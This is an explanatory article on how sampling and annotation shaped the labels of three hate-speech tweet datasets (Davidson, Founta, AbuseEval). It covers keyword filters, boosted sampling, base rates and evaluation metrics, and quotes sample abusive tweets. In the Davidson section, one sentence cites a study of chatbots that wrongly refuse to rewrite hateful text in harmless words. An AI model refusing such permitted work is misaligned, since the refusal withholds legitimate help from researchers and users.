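# The Davidson, Founta and AbuseEval Twitter datasets: how sampling and annotation shaped their labels

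## The three datasets and the terms needed to compare them

The Davidson dataset, the Founta dataset and AbuseEval are three collections of English-language tweets from Twitter (now X). Human readers gave the tweets labels such as "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal". Researchers use the labelled tweets to build and test programs that detect hateful and abusive posts. The first two datasets, introduced in 2017 and 2018, are each named after their paper's lead author. AbuseEval came out in 2020.

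Most of these programs are supervised classifiers, which learn to sort texts into categories from a large number of labeled examples, as Madukwe, Gao and Xue explain in *In Data We Trust* (2020), a critical survey of hate speech datasets. During training, the program's internal settings change step by step until its outputs match the labels on the training tweets. The researchers then run it on tweets that they held back and compare its outputs with the labels on those tweets. Because the labels are used for both training and testing, a classifier that reproduces every mistake the annotators made gets a perfect score.

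### The Davidson dataset

Many earlier detectors flagged any message that contained certain words. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, objected that this lumps together speech that expresses hatred of a group and language that is crude or insulting but doesn't express such hatred. Their examples of the latter include people quoting rap lyrics and teenagers using homophobic slurs while playing video games. The second example may not be so harmless, but the distinction matters because hate speech can bring a fine or prison in many countries, and a detector that can't tell the two apart labels many ordinary users as hate speakers.

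Davidson's team used three labels: hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, and neither. They gathered tweets by keyword sampling, which means collecting only posts that contain words from a chosen list, or lexicon. Their lexicon came from Hatebase, a website that compiles words and phrases that internet users identify as hate speech. They labelled the tweets by crowdsourcing, which means splitting the work among many online workers, or annotators, in this case found through a platform called CrowdFlower. At least three annotators labelled each tweet. A judgment is one annotator's label for one tweet, and a tweet's majority label is the one that most of its annotators chose.

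Annotation for the Davidson dataset produced 24,802 labeled tweets, 76% with the majority label "offensive" and only 5% with "hate speech". The released file has 24,783 tweets, and the shares there are 77.4% and 5.8%, according to the appendix of *HateCheck* (2020), a suite of tests for hate speech detectors.

The Davidson dataset is still in use, though not always to separate hate speech from offensive language, as Davidson and colleagues intended. *An Explainable DistilBERT-BiLSTM-Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection* (2026) describes a detector trained once with the three original labels and once with hate speech and offensive language merged into a single "hate" class. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of chatbots that wrongly refuse to rewrite hateful text in harmless words, uses about 20,000 tweets from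 the dataset, which is roughly everything except the "neither" class.

### The Founta dataset

Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, objected that researchers chose among overlapping labels ("offensive", "abusive", "aggressive", "hateful") without justifying the choice. To build a large dataset with tested labels, they first tried out seven labels on 300 tweets, looked at which ones crowd workers confused, and merged or dropped labels until four remained: abusive, hateful, spam and normal. Crowd workers then labelled 80,000 tweets, with five judgments per tweet. The tweets came from boosted random sampling, in which researchers take a random sample and add posts that are likely to be abusive. The added tweets made up 12.5% of this dataset.

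Two versions of this dataset are in circulation, and their contents differ. Founta and colleagues first published it as a list of tweet IDs, which other researchers could use to fetch the texts from Twitter. Because users delete tweets and close accounts, Madukwe and colleagues could find only 18,943 of the 80,000 tweets by June 2020. Founta and colleagues now supply the texts on request. Their data record, *Restricted Dataset for "Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior"* (2020), describes a file of about 100,000 tweets, each with its majority label and the number of votes for that label. Because of retweets, about 8,000 entries repeat a text already in the file.

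The shares also differ. In the 2018 paper, 11% of all judgments were "abusive", while in the released file 27.2% of tweets have "abusive" as their majority label. Counting tweets instead of judgments can shift a share, but hardly by that much. Founta and colleagues had announced that they would add more boosted data, so the released file probably has a higher share of abusive tweets than the original 80,000 did.

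### AbuseEval and the typology behind it

In *Understanding Abuse*, Waseem, Davidson (of the Davidson dataset) and colleagues (2017) pointed out that some messages one team labelled hate speech were only "derogatory" or "offensive" to another. They proposed classifying abusive language by two distinctions. The first is whether it is directed at a specific person or entity or generalised to a whole group, such as an ethnicity. The second is whether it is explicit, so that the wording leaves little doubt, or implicit, so that the reader has to infer the abuse.

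"You're a sad little f*ck" is directed and explicit. "you're intelligence is so breathtaking!!!!!!" is directed and implicit, because it was a sarcastic reply to a beauty pageant contestant's poor answer and reads as a compliment without that context. "most of them come north and are good at just mowing lawns", where "them" means an ethnic group, is generalised and implicit. Waseem and colleagues give only vicious examples of generalised, explicit abuse. A milder one is the tweet "F*CK liberals. Forever.", which *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!* (Caselli, Basile and colleagues, 2020) classes as explicit abuse.

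The second question matters most for detection. A word list can catch some explicit abuse, but it is much less useful for implicit abuse, such as when users of some forums use "skypes" as a code word for Jews. Waseem and colleagues expected implicit abuse to be harder for humans to label too, because annotators often lack the context.

Caselli and colleagues started from the typology when they made AbuseEval. An earlier dataset, the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID), already recorded targets. *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (2019) introduced it. Its labels record whether a tweet is offensive, whether the offence has a target, and what kind of target, but not how openly the tweet expresses its abuse. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues report in *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (2019) that about 800 teams signed up for a public competition that used OLID,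 and 115 submitted results.

AbuseEval is a second set of labels for the 14,100 tweets in OLID. Caselli and colleagues reread the 4,640 tweets that OLID labels offensive and sorted them into explicit abuse, implicit abuse and not abusive. They counted the other 9,460 as not abusive without rereading them. The three people who tested the guidelines, on a sample of 100 tweets, were all co-authors of the paper.

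### The datasets side by side

| | Davidson dataset | Founta dataset | AbuseEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 |
| Size | 24,802 tweets in the paper; 24,783 in the released file | 80,000 tweets in the paper; 99,996 in the released file | 14,100 tweets |
| Source | Past tweets of 33,458 Twitter users | Twitter's public stream, 30 March to 9 April 2017 | The tweets of OLID (2019) |
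| Sampling | Keyword sampling with the Hatebase lexicon | Boosted random sampling | As in OLID, chiefly keyword sampling |
| Labels | Hate speech, offensive, neither | Abusive, hateful, spam, normal | Explicit abuse, implicit abuse, not abusive |
| Annotators | Crowd workers, at least three per tweet | Crowd workers, five per tweet | Authors of the paper, for the tweets that OLID labels offensive |
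| Headline shares | Tweets in the file: 77.4% offensive, 16.8% neither, 5.8% hate speech | Judgments in the paper: 59% normal, 22.5% spam, 11% abusive, 7.5% hateful. Tweets in the file: 53.9% normal, 27.2% abusive, 14.0% spam, 5.0% hateful | Tweets: 79.2% not abusive, 15.1% explicit, 5.7% implicit |

### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of the tweets a detector flags that have the label in question. Recall is the share of the tweets with that label that the detector flags. The classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained in 2017 had a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.61 for hate speech. Out of 100 tweets that the annotators labelled as hate speech, it would flag 61 and miss 39. It would also flag 78 tweets with other labels, so 61 of its 139 flags, or 44%, would be correct.

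F1 combines the two numbers through their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 here is 2 × 0.44 × 0.61 / 1.05, or about 0.51. It is more complicated than the plain average of precision and recall, but harder to inflate. A detector that flagged every tweet in the Davidson file would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.058. The plain average would be 0.529, slightly higher than the real classifier's 0.525, but its F1 would be only 0.11.

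Scores over a whole dataset can also mislead, because the largest classes dominate them. The same 2017 classifier had an overall F1 of 0.90, but more than three quarters of the tweets are "offensive", so this score reveals very little about how well it detects hate speech. Researchers therefore often report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores of all classes, each with equal weight. The two kinds of score can differ widely. *HateCheck* tested a version of BERT, a standard language model of the time, that was trained to classify the Davidson tweets as hateful or not hateful. It labelled 91.5% of the test tweets correctly, and its macro F1 was 70.8 out of 100. A program that always answered "not hateful" would label 94.2% of the tweets correctly, but its macro F1 would be about 49.

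### Base rates and label distributions

The shares in the table are label distributions, which give the proportion of a dataset's posts, or of the votes on them, that went to each label, whereas the base rate is the share of all posts on the platform, before any selection, that are of a given kind. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) estimated the base rate of hateful tweets in *HateDay* by drawing 20,000 random tweets from 21 September 2022 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average 0.7% were hateful, and the share was below 2% in every language and country. Founta and colleagues put abusive tweets at between 0.1% and 3% of all tweets, depending on the label.

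The base rate of hate speech depends on the language and on what counts as hate. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), which applies Twitter's own hate policy, gives 0.60% for French and 0.11% for Portuguese, and describes the rate for English as relatively low. These estimates are all far below the 5.8% in the Davidson file.

This difference affects precision. Suppose a detector catches 61% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 5% of all others. In 10,000 tweets with the Davidson mix, it flags 354 of the 580 hateful tweets and 471 others, so its precision is 43%. In 10,000 random tweets with a base rate of 0.7%, the same detector flags 43 of the 70 hateful tweets and about 497 others, so its precision falls to 8%. The fall might be smaller in practice, because ordinary tweets contain fewer of the swear words and slurs that cause false flags. The 2017 classifier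 wrongly flagged only about 2% of innocuous tweets. At that rate, precision would still be only 18%.

### Three pictures of one platform

All three datasets come from Twitter, and their papers appeared within three years of one another, but their label proportions differ. About 77% of the Davidson tweets are labeled offensive, while most of the Founta tweets are labeled normal and about 79% of the AbuseEval tweets are labeled not abusive.

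Part of the contrast comes only from how the labels are named, so it helps to convert them to a common form. *Privacy-Preserving Online Content Moderation* (2022) does this for two of the datasets by removing spam and reducing all other labels to "harmful" or "normal". The share of harmful tweets still differs widely, at 83% in Davidson and 37.4% in Founta. Converting AbuseEval the same way, by combining explicit and implicit abuse, gives 21%.

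Two datasets can have different shares of abusive tweets because the researchers chose different tweets or because they had annotators judge the tweets differently. AbuseEval shows the effect of the second cause alone, because it relabels OLID's tweets. OLID labels 4,640 of its 14,100 tweets offensive, or 33%. AbuseEval labels 2,927 of those 4,640 abusive, which is 21% of the whole dataset. The 12-point drop comes from the definitions and the people who applied them. The share could only fall, though, because any abuse among the tweets that OLID calls not offensive stayed "not abusive". The gap between Davidson's 83% and Founta's 37.4% is harder to divide between the two causes, since the two teams differed in how they picked tweets, what they asked crowd workers and how many votes they collected.

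## How the tweets were chosen

### Why researchers don't label random tweets

Labelling a random sample of tweets is the simplest way to build a dataset of hateful tweets, but it would find very few of them. In the *HateDay* samples of Tonneau and colleagues, 0.4% of the English tweets were hateful, or about 80 out of 20,000. The share was 0.5% for users in the United States, 0.2% for Kenya and 1.7% for India. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful, such as ordinary insults and swearing, were more common. The ratio of these to hateful tweets ranged from 2.5 in French to 19 in Portuguese.

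The team recorded tweets ten minutes after posting, so Twitter may already have removed a few hateful ones, which would lower these numbers. They also counted attacks on political groups as hate speech ("Greens are vermin" is one of their examples), which raises the numbers because politics was among the most common targets in English. A definition limited to race, religion, gender and similar traits would probably give less than 0.4%.

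The Davidson file has 1,430 tweets labelled hate speech. To find that many by random sampling, a team would have to label about 357,500 English tweets, which at three judgments per tweet is more than a million judgments. The cost would depend heavily on the task. At the rate Founta and colleagues first paid, five cents for ten tweets, it would be about $5,400. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, report spending about $5,000 on three judgments for each of 9,667 tweets, with a more elaborate questionnaire. At their rate, the cost would be about $185,000.

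Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that none of six frequently cited datasets came from pure random sampling. They distinguish boosted random sampling from what they call biased sampling, in which researchers' search criteria, usually keywords, limit from the start which posts can be included. Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, put the Davidson dataset and OLID (and therefore AbuseEval) in the biased group and the Founta dataset in the boosted one.

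### The Davidson dataset: from words to users to tweets

Davidson and colleagues started from the Hatebase lexicon. Hatebase's guidance page for contributors, *What qualifies as hate speech?*, defines a hate term as one in common use that sorts a specific group of people by malignant or subjective attributes. Elsewhere on the site, Hatebase explained that it was concentrating on vocabulary, as "low-hanging fruit", and would get to context over time. An entry in the lexicon therefore means that people can use a word as a slur, but doesn't indicate how often they do.

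The team then searched Twitter for tweets containing the terms, which led them to 33,458 users. They downloaded each user's timeline of past tweets and got 85.4 million tweets, or about 2,550 per person. From the timeline tweets that contained a term, they drew 25,000 at random and sent them to the crowd workers.

The tweets came from the timelines of users who had all used at least one listed term, so abuse was probably more common in the pool than on Twitter as a whole. Because the team sampled tweets rather than users, someone with 200 matching tweets was 200 times as likely to be drawn as someone with one. This kind of skew was extreme in a dataset that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016, where Wiegand and colleagues found that a single account had written 99% of the racist tweets. The Davidson sample has fewer tweets than the pool had users, so it can't be that skewed on average, but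 Davidson and colleagues don't report how many tweets each user contributed.

Many of the matches were harmless. The Hatebase list included "charlie" and "bird", and Davidson and colleagues found that words like these had brought in most of the tweets their classifier was most certain were neither hateful nor offensive. Yin and Zubiaga quote a tweet beginning "Charlie Sheen engaged to porn star" as an example of the spam-like posts in the harmless classes of the Davidson dataset and AbuseEval. It was presumably collected because it contained "Charlie".

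Because so few of the matching tweets turned out to be hate speech, Davidson and colleagues recommended that anyone who has to use a lexicon choose a short, precise one over a long one that catches more, and they published a trimmed version of the Hatebase list. Even a trimmed list can let in tweets that aren't hate speech. *Peer to Peer Hate* (2018), a study of people who post hate speech and the people they attack, also collected tweets with Hatebase phrases. Its researchers went through the phrases five times and removed those that had other uses or depended strongly on context, but they still had to add a classifier to remove tweets that weren't hate speech. A list of phrases can't fully solve this problem because the same phrase can be an attack in one tweet and a complaint about an attack in another.

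The Davidson search would now be difficult to repeat exactly because Hatebase retired in 2022 and closed its API. People can still browse the site as an archive.

### What a filter does to the share of abuse

A word filter misses hateful posts that contain no listed word and catches harmless posts that contain one. Rahman and colleagues draw this as two overlapping circles, one for hateful posts and one for posts with a listed word, where the overlap is the hate that the filter finds. One of their examples of a harmless match is "Don't call me black no more. That word is just a color".

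With three numbers one can work out how much abuse the selected tweets will contain. Call the base rate b, the share of abusive posts that match the filter h, and the share of all other posts that match it f. Out of N tweets, b × N are abusive, and b × h × N of those get through. Of the other (1 − b) × N tweets, (1 − b) × f × N get through. The share of abuse among the selected tweets is then

share = b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

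This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, applied to the fact that a tweet matched.

Yin and Zubiaga's counts give realistic values for h and f. They searched the released Founta file for about 1,800 slurs and swear words from Hatebase and the website No Swearing. A listed word appears in about 82% of the tweets labelled abusive or hateful and in about 8% of the others. If the base rate is 3%, the top of the range that Founta and colleagues give, a random sample of 10,000 tweets contains 300 abusive tweets and 9,700 others. The filter keeps 246 of the abusive tweets and 776 of the others, so 24% of the 1,022 selected tweets are abusive, eight times the base rate. The annotators read about a tenth of the tweets and still see most of the abuse, but they never see the 54 abusive tweets that contain no listed word.

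The same rule is easier to use with odds, the ratio of abusive to other tweets. The filter multiplies the odds by h / f, which is about 10 in this example. If the base rate is very low, the filtered sample will still contain little abuse. For example, if only 0.1% of tweets are abusive, the same filter produces a sample with about 1% abuse.

The 82% and 8% are both probably too high for ordinary tweets, because every tweet in the boosted part of the Founta dataset contains a listed word by design. OLID was not collected with a list of slurs, and by Yin and Zubiaga's counts, a listed word appears in 32% of its offensive tweets and 6% of the rest. At those rates, a listed word raises the odds that a tweet is offensive only about fivefold, which turns a base rate of 3% into 14%. A fair guess is that, at that base rate, between 14% and 24% of the tweets matching a long list of slurs and swear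 words would be offensive.

Hate speech makes up 5.8% of the tweets in the Davidson dataset, compared with 0.4% of the random English tweets in *HateDay*, so the odds are about 15 times higher. The difference can't be attributed to the word list alone, because the choice of users had already raised the base rate, and the two teams worked five years apart with different annotators and definitions. Still, a filter of this kind would be expected to produce an increase of this size.

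The filter didn't favour hate speech over crude language. The Davidson file has 13 offensive tweets for every hateful one, which is within the range of 2.5 to 19 that Tonneau and colleagues found in random tweets. This may be because hateful tweets match the word list less often. In the released Founta file, 87% of abusive tweets contain a listed word but only 54% of hateful ones do, so filtering by those words would raise the share of abusive tweets more than the share of hateful ones. Yin and Zubiaga similarly conclude from all three datasets that searching for words brings in more offensive posts, but that a smaller share of those posts is abuse in the stricter sense. The three teams gave annotators different definitions, which weakens this comparison, but the effect follows from the formula whenever hateful tweets match the list less often than merely offensive ones.

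Classifiers can replace a word list as the filter. Rahman and colleagues trained several classifiers on five older datasets, including the Davidson dataset, ran them over a large random collection of tweets, and drew their sample from all tweets that at least one classifier scored above a threshold. About 14% of the selected tweets were hateful, more than twice the share in the Davidson file. Because the five older datasets came mostly from keyword searches, the new sample presumably still favors some of the same vocabulary.

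### The Founta dataset: a random sample with an added part

Founta and colleagues collected all 32 million tweets that Twitter's free public stream supplied over eleven days. The stream carried 1% of all traffic.

They relied on Twitter to make the sample random. According to *Annotating Antisemitic Online Content. Towards an Applicable Definition of Antisemitism* (2019), which used a larger 10% stream, the Indiana University group that collected it warned that nobody outside Twitter knows what biases there are, because the company does the sampling. Even a truly random sample of tweets isn't a representative sample of users, because people who tweet a lot appear in it more often.

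The team then removed tweets their rules flagged as spam, retweets that added nothing new, tweets with hardly any text, and tweets not in English. The rules missed a lot of spam, since crowd workers later gave 22.5% of their votes to the "spam" label.

For each remaining tweet, the team counted the words that appeared on the Hatebase or No Swearing lists and computed a polarity score with TextBlob, a Python library that rates how positive or negative a text's wording is on a scale from −1 to 1. The boosted part included only tweets with a polarity below −0.7 and at least one listed word. This rule kept cheerful tweets with swear words out of the boosted part, along with contemptuous tweets in polite language, such as the sarcastic remark about the pageant contestant's "breathtaking" intelligence. The final 80,000 tweets consisted of 10,000 boosted and 70,000 random ones.

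The share of abuse in such a mixture is a weighted average. If w is the boosted part's share of the dataset, B the share of abuse in the boosted part and R the share in the random part, then

share = w × B + (1 − w) × R

Here w is 0.125. Founta and colleagues don't state B and R directly, but they compare the 10,000 boosted tweets with 10,000 random ones. They write that abusive and hateful labels add up to "almost half the annotations" across this balanced set. "Abusive" in the boosted part and "normal" in the random part are each about 35%, while "abusive" and "hateful" together are only about 4% in the random part.

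These percentages only make sense as shares of both groups of 10,000 combined. If each were a share of its own group, only 35% of the votes on random tweets would be "normal". Random tweets make up seven eighths of the dataset, so even if every vote on the boosted tweets were "normal", the overall share could not exceed 43%, and the paper reports 59%. Doubling the percentages gives the share within each group. In the random part, about 8% of votes were abusive or hateful. In the boosted part, if "almost half" means 47%, the remaining 43% doubles to 86%.

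With these values, the formula gives 0.125 × 0.86 + 0.875 × 0.08 = 0.1775, or about 18%, close to the reported total of 18.5%. The 8% and 86% are inferred from the paper's wording, and Founta and colleagues did not publish them. But two further checks against the team's small trial rounds support them.

The trial sample had 300 tweets, a third of them boosted. With the same B and R, the formula predicts that 34% of the votes would go to some kind of abuse. In the first trial round, workers gave 53% of their votes to "normal" and 15% to "spam", leaving 32% for the kinds of abuse. For the second round, the team kept only the 88 tweets that workers had marked as inappropriate with high agreement. Of these, 92% came from the boosted part, which means the team kept 81 of the roughly 100 boosted tweets and 7 of the roughly 200 random ones.

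Those 7 tweets are 3.5% of the random ones, much less than 8% and close to the 3% that Founta and colleagues give as the upper limit for Twitter. The 8% is probably higher because it counts votes. If one worker in five calls a tweet abusive, that vote is counted even though the tweet is labelled "normal". Counting tweets should therefore give a lower share for the whole dataset too. The trial's rates would put that share at about 13%, and Wiegand and colleagues report 14.1% abusive in a version with 59,357 tweets.

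By the estimates above, the boosted eighth of the dataset supplies 10.75 of the 17.75 percentage points of abusive and hateful votes, or about 60%. Most of what a classifier learns about abuse from this dataset therefore comes from tweets selected using a word list and a sentiment score. Wiegand and colleagues describe boosted random sampling as the closest to random sampling among the methods they reviewed, which fits the harmless tweets but not the abusive ones.

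The overall share of abuse also rises by about eight points for every ten-point increase in w. According to Rahman and colleagues, the team added 20,000 tweets after publication. If all of these were boosted, w would be 30% and the formula would give 31%, close to the 32% of tweets in the released file whose majority label is abusive or hateful.

### OLID: phrases, politics and Twitter's own filter

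AbuseEval took over its tweets from OLID, whose makers, Zampieri and colleagues, searched for phrases that often occur in offensive messages without being offensive themselves. They first tried nine searches in a trial of 300 tweets, labelled by six experts. *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* lists the share of offensive tweets that each search produced:

| Search | Offensive tweets | Share of the final dataset |
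|---|---|---|
| medical marijuana | 0.0% (trial) | dropped |
| they are | 5.9% (trial) | dropped |
| Replies to @NewYorker | 8.3% (trial) | dropped |
| you are | 21.0% | 12.5% |
| she is | 26.6% | 12.5% |
| he is | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Tweets that Twitter flagged as unsafe | 58.9% | 12.5% |
| Replies to @BreitBartNews | 31.6% | 8.3% |
| gun control | 34.7% | 8.3% |
| MAGA | 27.7% | 8.3% |
| antifa | 26.7% | 8.3% |
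| conservatives | 23.2% | 8.3% |
| liberals | 38.0% | 8.3% |

The last column follows from how the team divided the dataset. Half of the tweets were to come from the six political searches and half from the four non-political ones, split evenly among the searches in each half.

OLID is thus also a mixture, with ten parts instead of two. The non-political searches average 34.7% offensive tweets and the political ones 30.3%, so the weighted average should come to 32.5%. The actual figure is 32.9%, or 4,640 out of 14,100. Zampieri and colleagues wanted about 30% offensive tweets and dropped searches that yielded too few. The 33% in OLID and the 21% that remains in AbuseEval after relabelling result from that target, so they can't be used to estimate how much abuse there is on Twitter.

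The trial gave weak evidence for choosing the searches. It had 300 tweets over nine searches, or about 33 each, so the shares for the dropped searches are based on a few offensive tweets or none. The shares could also change a lot in a larger sample. For "he is", the share of offensive tweets rose from 15% in the trial to 32.4% in the full dataset, and the team had kept that search only because dropping it while keeping "she is" would have introduced a gender bias. The share for "they are" might have risen too. Of the phrases on the list, people would most naturally use "they are" to make claims about a whole group, so dropping it may matter more than its 5.9% share in the trial suggests.

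The search "-filter:safe" returned the highest share of tweets labeled offensive, 58.9%. According to Twitter's *Standard search operators*, a reference page for programmers, a minus sign excludes whatever follows it. Twitter told ordinary users that its safe search mode hides "potentially sensitive content", so this search returns the tweets that the filter would have hidden. They make up one eighth of OLID but over a fifth of the tweets it labels offensive. If the other three non-political searches had supplied tweets in their place, the offensive share of OLID would have been about 28.5%.

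Twitter's moderation therefore affected which tweets were sampled, under rules that aren't documented with the dataset. Not all sensitive content is abusive. The word "pornhub" is among the ten that Caselli and colleagues found most typical of offensive tweets in OLID's training part, so some of the flagged tweets were probably just sexual. The reference page no longer lists the filter, and the search would be hard to repeat today.

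Caselli and colleagues concluded from those typical words that OLID's way of retrieving tweets seemed somewhat biased towards explicit offence. This is a little odd for a dataset built on phrases like "you are" and "she is", which should bring in veiled insults as readily as open ones. The flagged tweets may partly explain this, if Twitter's filter reacted to wording. It's also possible that the searches brought in veiled insults but the crowd workers didn't recognise them, or that most abuse on Twitter is explicit. Wiegand and colleagues also found mostly explicit abuse in boosted random samples. They raised the last two possibilities as explanations but left the question open.

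## What the chosen tweets contain and what they leave out

### Counting explicit abuse with a lexicon

The way researchers choose tweets affects the kind of abuse in a dataset as well as the amount. To compare six datasets, Wiegand and colleagues merged each one's labels into "abuse" and "no abuse". They counted an abusive post as explicit if it contained at least one word from a lexicon of abusive words, and as implicit otherwise. By this count, 75.9% of the abuse in the Founta dataset was explicit, compared with 44.4% in the tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016.

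Wiegand and colleagues describe these shares as lower bounds, because no lexicon contains every abusive word. A post with a misspelled slur or a new insult counts as implicit even if the abuse is obvious. AbuseEval allows a rough check, because its annotators judged explicitness by reading the tweets. They labeled about 73% of the abusive tweets explicit. Words from the list of slurs and swear words that Yin and Zubiaga used appear in only 32% of the tweets that OLID labels offensive, or about 1,485 tweets. Even if all of these were among AbuseEval's 2,927 abusive tweets, only 51% of the abuse would count as explicit under the list, 22 points below the annotators' figure.

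A lexicon can also make the opposite error, matching an abusive post through a word unrelated to the abuse. In *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Razo and Kübler (2020) ran the lexicon on comments from Wikipedia talk pages, one of the six datasets. They found a listed word in 91% of the abusive comments but also in 77% of the others. The lexicon's 2,989 words came from a classifier trained on a smaller base lexicon, and three native speakers judged many words even in that base lexicon to be inoffensive, including "aloof" and "gossip". Razo and Kübler therefore made a shorter list of the words that at least two of the three speakers considered abusive.

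| Lexicon | Abusive words | Abusive comments with a listed word | Other comments with a listed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended | 2,989 | 90.8% | 76.9% |
| Base | 551 | 79.8% | 41.3% |
| Checked by native speakers | 151 | 64.0% | 14.8% |

One can correct for accidental matches. Call the true explicit share e, the share of abusive comments with a listed word m, and the share of harmless comments with one a. If implicit abuse contains listed words as often as harmless comments do, then m = e + (1 − e) × a, and so

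e = (m − a) / (1 − a)

This correction gives fairly consistent figures of 60% for the extended lexicon, 66% for the base one and 58% for the short one. But on Razo and Kübler's second corpus, which contains comments from the platform Civil Comments, it gives 61%, 43% and 19%, so it can't be used to determine how much of the abuse in that corpus is explicit.

Accidental matches are probably less of a problem for tweets, because a short text has fewer words that could match. The large gap between the Founta dataset and Waseem and Hovy's is therefore likely to be real, even if the exact shares aren't reliable. Wiegand and colleagues found a listed word in 76.9% of the abusive Wikipedia comments, compared with 90.8% in Razo and Kübler's sample. This difference is unexplained, but the two teams may have matched words differently.

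### Slur searches and topic searches

In Wiegand and colleagues' comparison, explicit abuse makes up 65% to 77% of the abuse in the three boosted random samples but only 33% to 51% in the three datasets with biased sampling. This seems to conflict with what a word filter should do, since a team that collects only posts containing slurs should find that nearly all the abuse is explicit.

The search methods explain the apparent conflict. The comparison didn't include the Davidson dataset, and the biased datasets it did include came mostly from topic searches. Waseem and Hovy searched for terms such as "victim card" and the hashtag of the Australian television show *My Kitchen Rules*. Another team picked Facebook pages about subjects that attract abuse. Selecting by topic puts little restriction on how the abuse is worded, so these datasets contain veiled insults as well as open ones.

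The filter formula from the previous section can be adapted to show the difference. Let e be the explicit share of all abuse in the pool, and let the search match a share h₁ of the explicit abuse and a share h₂ of the implicit abuse. The explicit share of the abuse it finds is then

e × h₁ / (e × h₁ + (1 − e) × h₂)

Suppose half of the abuse in the pool is explicit. If a list of slurs matches 80% of the explicit abuse and 5% of the implicit abuse, 94% of the abuse in the sample will be explicit. If a topic search matches 2% of both, the share stays at 50%. These numbers are made up, but any list of slurs must match only a small share of implicit abuse. In the Davidson dataset, implicit abuse could only get in if the tweet also contained a listed word, such as the ambiguous "bird".

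The high explicit share in the Founta dataset may also come from a word filter. By the rates in Founta and colleagues' trial sample, the boosted eighth of the dataset supplies about 77% of its abusive tweets, and every boosted tweet contains a word from their lists. That alone could account for the 75.9% explicit share, although the lexicon used to identify explicit abuse differs from those lists. The Founta dataset is therefore weak evidence that most abuse on Twitter is explicit. The Wikipedia comments are somewhat better evidence for other platforms. That sample was boosted with comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, without a word list, and 76.9% of the abuse was still explicit. However, moderators might notice open insults more easily than veiled ones and block accordingly.

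### Football commentators and three accounts

Wiegand and colleagues use Waseem and Hovy's dataset to show a different problem with topic searches. Many of its tweets are about women in sport, particularly whether women should commentate on football. People often make sexist remarks in that discussion, and the dataset has few tweets that mention football for any other reason.

To find the words most closely associated with abuse, Wiegand and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were independent. For a word and the label "abusive" it is

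PMI = log ( P(abusive | word) / P(abusive) )

In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, 35.3% of the tweets are abusive, so the maximum ratio is 1 / 0.353, or 2.8, for a word that appears only in abusive tweets. The ten words with the highest PMI include "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport". In the Founta dataset, all ten are swear words, slurs or insults such as "idiot".

A classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets can therefore score well by treating mentions of football as a sign of abuse. Wiegand and colleagues tested such a classifier on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but when the researchers read the tweets, they found that at most 5% were. So at most 25 of its 350 flags were correct, a precision of no more than about 7%.

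The researchers also removed words from the dataset, then trained and tested the classifier on what was left. Its macro F1 was 80.5 with all words and 76.3 without the 17 search terms that Waseem and Hovy had used. Removing 25 topic words instead, only 0.2% of the vocabulary, lowered it to 74.7. The researchers had picked these from the 100 words with the highest PMI because the words were unrelated to abuse.

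The removal test is weaker evidence than the football test. A classifier will usually do worse without some of its most informative words, whether or not they are misleading, and Wiegand and colleagues report no comparison with removing 25 equally informative words that do signal abuse. But they looked at only the top 100 words, so other topic words probably remained and the score of 74.7 may still be too high.

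By Wiegand and colleagues' counts, three accounts wrote about 4,240 of the roughly 5,700 abusive tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset, or 74%. One wrote nearly all the racist tweets, and the other two wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier can therefore do well by recognising three people's style and favourite subjects. Two other teams improved their results by giving their classifiers information about who wrote each tweet, but they tested this only on that dataset.

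Other topic-based datasets have similar associations. In one with many antisemitic posts, "CBS" and "Hollywood" are among the words that best predict abuse, because of the stereotype that Jews control the American media. Almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" are in abusive posts, although only 14.3% of all posts are abusive, a PMI ratio of 5.6.

AbuseEval's tweets could have the same problem, since half of OLID came from political searches. It seems much milder there, judging by the shares of offensive tweets that Zampieri and colleagues report for each search. The share for "liberals" is 1.2 times that of OLID as a whole, and the share for "conservatives" is 0.7 times. A classifier could learn from this that tweets about liberals are more likely to be offensive than tweets about conservatives, but it couldn't classify tweets well from that alone. These ratios are based on OLID's labels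 and might be different for AbuseEval's.

### Does the source of the text matter more?

Razo and Kübler objected that Wiegand and colleagues had compared datasets from different platforms, so the differences between Wikipedia comments, tweets and Facebook posts could come from the platforms rather than the sampling. Razo and Kübler therefore applied both kinds of sampling to each of two corpora, 312,737 Wikipedia comments and about 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments.

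The researchers drew samples of 20,000 comments from each of two corpora, Wikipedia and Civil Comments. They treated the random samples as boosted random samples, because the Wikipedia corpus had already been boosted when it was built and Civil Comments had probably gone through something similar. For the topic samples, they searched for words that aren't abusive but tend to attract abuse, such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism". They also drew single-topic samples from Civil Comments, using only comments that mentioned Trump.

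| | Abusive comments | Abusive comments with a word from the short lexicon |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, random | 9.5% | 64.0% |
| Wikipedia, many topics | 6.2% | 65.2% |
| Civil Comments, random | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| Civil Comments, many topics | 9.3% | 39.2% |
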